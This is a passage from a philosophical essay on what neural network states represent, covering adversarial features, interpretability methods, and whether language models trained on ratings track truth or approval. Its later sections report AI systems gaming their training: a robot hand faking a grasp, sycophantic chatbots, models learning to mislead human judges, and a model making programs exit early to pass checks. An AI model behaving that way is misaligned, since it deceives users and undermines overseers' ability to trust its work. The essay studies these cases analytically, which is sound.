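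To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, so that a trained network put it in a different class. The network might now classify a picture of a dog as a cat. They then gave each picture its new label and trained a new network on the results, which looked mislabeled to a person.

They then tested the fresh network on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. When they had chosen the new labels at random, it classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network with normal training and about 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old class, so that every dog might be labelled "cat". A person who learned from what was visible in those training pictures would have learned the wrong answers, but the network still classified 43.7% of ordinary pictures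 correctly. It must have learned to do so from the tiny alterations, so the alterations in pictures labelled "cat" contained patterns that go with cats in real photographs.

This adds to the list of candidates. If a network's state responds to cats partly through such a pattern, then *cat*, *cat-shaped thing* and *furry thing* are all incomplete. Relying on the pattern also lowered the error, so it was not merely present, as the mites on the frog's flies were.

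Not every adversarial example uses a pattern in the data, as Ilyas and colleagues allowed. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated two kinds by training four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random seeds. An alteration that also changes the other networks' outputs probably uses a pattern in the data. One that affects only the attacked network is an "adversarial bug", which depends on that network's particular weights. Bugs were also fragile. When the researchers cropped, tilted or recoloured pictures designed to fool only one network, about 86% went back to their original class, whereas ordinary adversarial pictures kept the false class about 95% of the time.

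### Real features or artefacts?

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, suggests that the patterns that do predict the answer might be artefacts rather than real features of cats. An artefact is useful for prediction but is partly produced by whatever processes the signal. For example, a lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light was, though there was no flare in the scene. Buckner also describes getting visual migraines while cycling through a certain forest in Germany, and nowhere else in the country. The jagged shapes he saw were a reliable sign that he was in the forest, but they were not part of it.

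However, a pattern that people fail to see is not necessarily an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks dull to us may have strong contrasts for them. Those contrasts are real, and a theory of bird courtship that left them out would be poor.

Buckner suggests checking whether very different learning methods find the same pattern, and whether the pattern can be used to control the thing it predicts. A migraine fails the second test, because treating it does nothing to the forest. But he also thinks that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose of the investigation. A lens flare is a defect in most photographs, but the director J.J. Abrams deliberately included them in a *Star Trek* film. If Buckner is right, even a complete description of the pattern would not settle whether a network that relies on it is making a mistake.

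### Changing the inner states

Conflicting inputs test the network as a whole, but the disjunction problem is about the content of a particular inner state. Activation patching helps find that state. A researcher runs the network on a clip with a fly and saves the activity of every unit. The researcher then runs it on a clip without a fly, replaces the activity of a few units in a chosen layer with the saved values, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer changes from no to yes, the difference in those units was enough to change it, at least for this pair of clips.

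*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the inner state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. Patching is much better at finding vehicles than contents. If the fly in the first clip has wings and is also a small, dark, moving thing, the saved activity may carry information about either property, and the patch transfers all of it. To separate the two properties, the researcher needs a clip with one but not the other, as in a conflict test.

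More sophisticated methods have the same limit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss methods that look for separate concepts in a model's activity by comparing varied examples. If the topic of a text changes whenever its sentiment does, these methods cannot recover either one separately. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised, so the difference appears only if someone brings a magnet. Williams and colleagues report a similar criticism by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding of a method that erases a property from a network's activity. Harding argues that the method's results do not distinguish the property from others that may be confounded with it.

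Another technique, steering, pushes a model's activity in a chosen direction. Researchers often find directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept. The rewritten activity is b + Dz, where z lists how active each feature is, D holds each feature's direction, and b is a constant. To steer the model, the researcher changes one number in z, recomputes b + Dz, and lets the model continue from the result.

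The rewritten version never matches h exactly, so replacing h with it can change the model's output even if the researcher leaves z alone. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the mismatch by adding only the intended change to h. The new activity is h + D(z′ − z), where z′ is the edited list.

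Even a clean edit can put a network in a state it never enters on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this across a wide range of methods. The divergence is sometimes harmless, but sometimes the edited network's behavior is poor evidence of how the network normally works.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case of the harmful sort, which Makelov and colleagues identified in 2024. A simple version needs only two units. The first is 1 when a clip contains a fly and −1 when it does not, but no later unit uses it. The second strongly affects the answer but is always 0 in normal use. The pair is therefore at (1, 0) for a fly and (−1, 0) otherwise. If a researcher patches the diagonal direction, along which both units increase equally, by copying the fly clip's position on it into a clip without a fly, the second clip's pair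 moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second unit is now active, and the answer changes to yes.

The network never used this route to detect flies, so the patch shows only what the second unit can do, and it would be a mistake to call that unit the network's fly detector. The mistake is serious on the selected-effects account, because a state's function depends on what it did during training, and the second unit did nothing during training.

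### Coffee and coffins

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to examine one by one. Researchers usually have a language model read passages in which a feature is active and write a short description. They then check whether the description predicts when the feature will be active in other passages.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested such descriptions on Llama 3.1, an openly available language model. A feature in one of its middle layers was described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", which was mostly accurate. The feature responded to "espresso" as well as "coffee", and to German and Japanese versions of the same text. The model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with coffee when the researchers amplified the feature.

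A feature in a later layer, described as "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally wrote about a coffin next, but when they strongly suppressed the feature, it used words like "casket" instead. Another feature, supposedly about Morocco, responded to other words containing "mor".

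This is a small disjunction problem, with "coffin" in the role of the pellet. In most text, "coff" is the start of "coffee", so a description based on typical passages fits both the drink and the letters. The two coffee features had nearly the same description, and only tests with espresso and coffins showed how different they were. The test with unusual inputs and the test with altered inner states also agreed here, which makes the result more convincing than either would be alone. Still, the researchers suppressed the feature by adding −20 times its normal activity, which leaves it at −19 times its usual value, a level that ordinary text would presumably never produce.

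*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) re-examined the largest public collection of descriptions by human experts and found that 82.1% of features had a description that also fitted another feature. The usual scoring cannot detect this overlap because it checks only whether a description predicts one feature's activity. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a description as well supported only if it also passes tests with difficult counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

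### Is the surprising answer a mistake?

Suppose a test works perfectly and shows that the speck network responds to small, dark, moving things whether or not they have wings. We then know how the network is disposed to respond. As with the frog, we still do not know whether the network is wrong about the pellet, because that depends on what its state means. We could read each output from further tests either as a mistake about flies or as a correct report of a speck.

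Geirhos and colleagues showed people pictures of cats with elephant skin and told them, "There is no right or wrong answer". That was sensible, because nothing in such a picture makes "cat" correct and "elephant" incorrect. Buckner thinks adversarial pictures usually lack a right answer too. This seems too strong for a photograph of a panda with a few invisible changes, which is still a photograph of a panda. But we can't infer from what the photograph shows whether the network's state represents pandas or some pattern that usually accompanies them.

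Changing a network's internal states can show that a state drives the answer, and that later parts of the network use it as they would if a fly were present. But it does not solve the disjunction problem outside the training data. If the change creates a combination of activity that never occurred in training, no past success sets a standard for that combination.

A teleosemanticist can reply by combining tests with the network's training history. The history shows which properties helped to lower the error, and the tests show which of these the network now responds to, so using both narrows the candidates further than using either alone. In the speck network's training, both wings and specks predicted the right answer, and a test with a pellet shows that the network responds to the specks.

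The combination also gives a principled reason to call some surprising answers mistakes. An adversarial bug changes the answer through a quirk of one set of weights, and no pattern in the training data rewarded that response. So if a bug makes a network answer "cat" to an image of a dog, the network has malfunctioned. If the alteration instead adds one of Ilyas and colleagues' predictive patterns, the network is doing what lowered its error in training, and its state may correctly represent the pattern. The two altered images could look identical to us and get the same answer from the attacked network, so Crawford and colleagues had to train other networks on the same data to tell such cases apart.

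This reply works only for properties that someone has identified, and it still needs a limit on which tests count. No network or frog can tell a fly from a perfect decoy, so neither could represent flies if a state represented only the property it tracked in every possible conflict between properties. A teleosemanticist can exclude such decoys by counting only conditions like those in which the state acquired its function. But in those conditions, flies and the patterns of light they produce always occurred together, so no permitted test can show which of them the state represents.

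## Text, human ratings and the trainer's purpose

A language model learns of a fact only through text, much as a frog detects a fly only through the light that reaches its eye. In pretraining, which is most of its training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of writing. This text covers nearly every subject, so it separates many properties that would occur together in a single pond or hospital. But the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland affects the model only through sentences, and nearly all sentences on the subject are correct. A state that helps the model complete "The capital of Poland is" could therefore represent the fact, or only that "Warsaw" tends to come next.

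Most chatbots are then trained further on human ratings. Raters usually approve of true answers, so a state shaped by this training could represent either what is true or what raters will approve of.

### Facts or patterns of words

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model's states can represent the world even if the model was trained only on text. In the final version (2026), they take two conditions for this from teleosemantics. The state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

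Language models meet the condition about information fairly easily, because the people who wrote their training text live in the world. Their link to the world is indirect, but so are many of our own. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it.

The condition about selection is harder to meet, since pretraining rewards only correct prediction of the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function, and think it can give rise to an ultimate function that concerns the world. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model that tracks the situation can predict text while storing less than one that memorises descriptions. Training should therefore favour states that track the situation.

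Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its activity that corresponded to each square being "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in this activity, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of carrying information about the board. They expect pretraining to produce such functions only in limited domains, and regard ordinary text as a much messier case.

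The experiment shows that the network uses these states, but it leaves a disjunction problem. A state could represent that a square is "mine", or that the moves so far form one of the millions of lists that make it "mine". The rules of Othello determine the board from the list of moves, so these two properties occur together in every possible game. The first description is far simpler, but if that is the reason to prefer it, then simplicity rather than selection determines the content.

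Likely text can be false, even about ordinary facts. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is now wrong about the capital but right about the most likely next word. Williams holds that the model's training history determines which of these counts as success. Pretraining would never have corrected a sentence for being likely but false, so a model with only pretraining has the task of producing likely text.

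Such a model might still represent facts as a step towards predicting text. For example, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from a country's actual capital and then adjust its answer. One kind of evidence that a model represents facts is a structural correspondence, a mapping from inner states to things in the world that preserves the relations between them. In several language models, the names of similar colours produce similar activity.

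Williams warns that correspondences are easy to find. For example, distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids. In the colour result, people use the names of similar colours in similar sentences, so the activity may match the colours only because it matches how people use the words. Williams therefore requires that the model exploit the correspondence. Later processing has to be sensitive to the relations between the inner states, and the model's success has to depend on how well those relations match the ones in the world.

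Williams describes a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick that provides some evidence of sensitivity. In the study, models answered questions about capitals partly by adding a particular list of numbers to their activity. The list that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" could also turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. This shows that the models use a relation between inner states, but not whether that relation corresponds to the one between countries and their capitals or to a pattern in how people use the two sets of words.

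To find out whether a model relies on the actual capitals or on the statistics of the text, Williams proposes changing the model's activity so that it fits one or the other more closely. The two differ for countries like Australia, which people may well mention more often with Sydney than with Canberra. If a closer fit to the actual capitals improved the model's predictions more than a closer fit to the statistics did, the model was probably relying on the facts.

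Chen and colleagues came close to this test in 2023. They pushed the activity of two models away from the values that corresponded to a city's true location, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. But they did not test the rival correspondence with text. They also scored the models on true answers, whereas Williams thinks models with only pretraining should be scored on likely ones.

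### A borrowed connection to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on ratings is a more straightforward case. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truth and less falsehood. Direct preference optimization then makes the preferred answers more probable. The judges' choices depend on how the world is, so training favours inner states that carry information about the world. Those states can keep that function even if the model sometimes makes things up.

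The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that such a marginal procedure could hardly determine whether a model's states have content, since pretraining is what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having content. Many simple animals have states with content, and a system could produce impressive text without any.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to argue that states formed in pretraining represent statistics about which words occur together. It adds that further training redirects these states towards the human beliefs expressed in text and ratings. On this view, the model could still understand things, because understanding does not require states that represent the world.

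Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects the use of teleosemantics here altogether. The journal issue is dated 2023, but the paper came out in 2026 and answers the revised argument. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the animal that has the state also suffers when that state is wrong. When a person rates a chatbot's answer, they compare it with their own beliefs, and only a number enters the training program. The model's connection to the world is therefore derived from the rater's.

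Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. For them, "outside" soon comes to mean a deadly near-vacuum, and their language changes accordingly. The model keeps generating suggestions to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that borrowing explains how the model's states came to have content, and does not show that they lack it. In a 2026 post about the paper, they grant that a language model's complete dependence on human mediation is a substantial difference from animals. The Mars example is not decisive either. A settler who slept through the journey and woke up confused might give the same advice, and we would say the settler had a false belief about what was outside, rather than no belief.

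But the objection can be made without appealing to hunger or Mars. When a frog snaps at a small dark moving thing, it matters to the frog whether the thing is food, however much it looks like a fly, but once a rater has judged an answer, its truth makes no further difference to training. If F is the fact, J is the rater's judgement and R is the reward, then P(R | J, F) = P(R | J). The same holds in pretraining, with the actual next word in place of J.

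Theories like Millikan's tie content to what success requires. A model that learns from ratings succeeds whenever the rater approves, and the facts contribute to that success only by influencing the rater. Such theories therefore favour the conference paper's conclusion that the model's states represent what people believe.

Different raters hold different false beliefs, so when most of them reach the same verdict, the fact is often the only thing that led them all to it. Independent errors tend to cancel out over many ratings, so training rewards the truth on average. The case for truth as the content is much weaker where raters share an error.

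### When raters are wrong together

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses a claim that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The claim comes from a list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal. A network that learns faithfully from the ratings will learn the raters' errors too.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, engineers first train a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict which of two answers raters will prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). They then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

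Suppose that A is true and B is false but flattering. If 30% of raters wrongly prefer B, the scores that best fit the ratings put A ahead by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and training favours the truth despite the errors. If 70% prefer B, then B is ahead by the same margin and training favours the falsehood.

In an early example from 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers used people's ratings of short videos to train a simulated robot hand. The hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but it learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

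Language models do something similar with flattery. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues reported that five chatbots tended to shift their answers towards the user's opinions. They also analysed existing human ratings and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

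The problem persisted in later systems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had limited flattery. Later that year, Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, and that participants rated the flattering answers as better.

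In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human feedback and then asked people to judge, in limited time, whether the models' answers were correct. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programming problems.

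Truth and approval therefore sometimes diverged in these training histories, and when they did, training rewarded approval. The models may still have tracked truth. The X-ray classifiers could use both the lungs and the hospital ward, and a chatbot can similarly rely on the truth in most cases and on the user's opinion when that helps.

Other training methods reward true answers whether or not people find them persuasive. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model, released in January 2025, largely on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a program could check. The program compared final answers in mathematics with known ones and ran tests on code, so a persuasive style earned no reward. During this training, the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

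Automatic checking also leaves two candidates for what training rewards, passing the tests and being correct, since a program can do the first without the second. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned during training to make programs exit early in a way that counted as success, without doing the work. The reward depended only on passing the check, which had seemed to go together with being correct.

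Most questions also have no automatic check. A model might learn to track correctness in mathematics and approval in relationship advice, or it might extend one of these to both. The training data fit either outcome, much as bad medical advice fitted both a narrow and a general rule. There are also hints that models have internal states related to grading itself. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a 2026 forum post, describes an experiment that pushed a model's activity towards such a state. Another model judged the resulting answers to open-ended questions to be less agreeable and more Machiavellian. This is weak evidence about what the state represents, because people chose the label "automated grading", just as they chose "coffee" for the feature that responded to coffins.

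### Looking for truth inside the model

A more direct approach is to search a model's activity for a state that tracks truth. Researchers do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activity. Levinstein and Herrmann tested two such methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023).

One probe, trained on statements labeled "true" or "false", did well on statements like those in its training data but poorly on statements containing "not". The probe had picked up something that correlated with truth only in sentences of a certain form.

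The other method, by Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. It takes a statement s and its negation, and trains a probe to give each a probability p so as to minimise

(p(s) + p(not s) − 1)² + min(p(s), p(not s))².

The left-hand term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term is small if one of the probabilities is close to 0. A probe that gives every true statement a probability of 0.95 and its negation 0.05 therefore has an error of 0.0025.

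A probe that gives 0.95 to whatever most people believe also has a low error, since people who believe a statement usually reject its negation. A probe that gives 0.95 to every false statement does equally well, so the researcher has to decide afterwards which end of the scale to call "true". Levinstein and Herrmann argue that many properties other than truth satisfy the formula. In their tests, probes with a low error often failed to distinguish true from false statements.

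In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler overcame the difficulty with negation by training probes on both plain and negated statements. They found one direction that separates true from false in both kinds of statement, and another that reverses when a statement contains "not". This is the usual remedy of adding examples that have one property without the other.

Separating truth from what people believe would be much harder. The probe would need many true statements that most people reject but that the model has some way of getting right. Someone would also have to label these statements, and no labeller can correct for an error that everyone shares. Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses what the probe finds. Herrmann and Levinstein later made such use one of their conditions for counting a state as a model's belief.

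### What the trainer wanted

Fodor allowed that a mind could determine which property was selected for, as when Granny chose her zinnias for their price. Training a language model involves many minds. If a company trains a chatbot because it wants true answers, perhaps that purpose makes truth the property selected for, even where raters favour some other property.

In one sense this is right. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models are selected at least as much as other artefacts are, because people make many choices in designing them. A smoke alarm has the function of detecting fires because someone built it to do that, and a chatbot can have the function of answering truthfully for the same reason. But Coelho Mollo and Millière want to know whether a model's states have content that does not depend on anyone's interpretation. Content that came from the company's wishes would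 still depend on people, though on the trainers rather than the users. Williams similarly uses the training history to identify a model's task and doesn't let an investigator stipulate it.

The robot hand shows how far the result of training can be from the trainer's purpose. The researchers wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but the ratings rewarded whatever looked like grasping from the camera's position, and the network came to control where the hand appeared in the camera's view. Similarly, a company may want its chatbot to tell the truth, but the ratings may reward answers that people approve of, and the network may come to track something else that usually wins approval, such as agreement with the user.

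Suppose two companies run the same training program on the same ratings with the same random seeds. One company wants true answers, and the other wants answers that customers like. Both runs make the same updates and produce identical networks. If the trainer's purpose determined content, the two networks' states would represent different things, even though the difference in purpose had no effect on training.

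Teleosemanticists accept that identical networks can differ in content if their histories differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a network that got a trained model's weights by pure chance would represent nothing, because no training had selected those weights. But the two companies' networks also have the same selection history, so a theory of the network's own content should give both the same content.

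A purpose can matter when the trainer acts on it. The company that wants true answers might hire fact-checkers, or train several models and discard the ones that flatter. Its ratings or its choice of model would then differ from the other company's, and the states might differ in content as a result. Granny's purpose likewise matters because it determines which zinnias she plants next year.

It is less clear how to treat a purpose that the trainer would have acted on if the occasion had arisen. The two-weight network's clips left out the wingless pellet, and only the trainer's purpose seemed able to label it. Direct preference optimization leaves the same gap in language models because it works from a fixed list of comparisons. A reward model offers another possibility because it can score any answer. There is a fact about what reward an answer would have received even if the chatbot never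 produced it, just as there is a fact about where a small red ball would have landed in Sober's toy.

That fact concerns the reward model, not the trainer. If the trainer wants truth but the reward model would have scored a flattering falsehood higher, then training selected for whatever earns the higher score. Engineers tend to describe this from the trainer's point of view. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, another forum post, calls honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness "causal" features because they determine how good an action really is, and calls flattery, wordiness and apparent success "spurious". These are sensible terms for discussing what a company should aim for. In Sober's sense, however, flattery that won higher ratings was a cause of success, so training selected for it.

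A theory of the network's own content can therefore use the rewards the network received, what caused those rewards, and what the network now responds to. The trainer's purpose matters only through its effects on these. When a chatbot tells a user a flattering falsehood, it fails to do what the company wanted, but its inner state may still be correct if that state represents what raters will approve.

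A state shaped by human ratings may also represent something other than truth or approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's training is so unlike an animal's life that the contents of the model's states may not match human concepts. The state might track a property with no ordinary name, such as being an answer in which a rater with three minutes to check it will find no fault.
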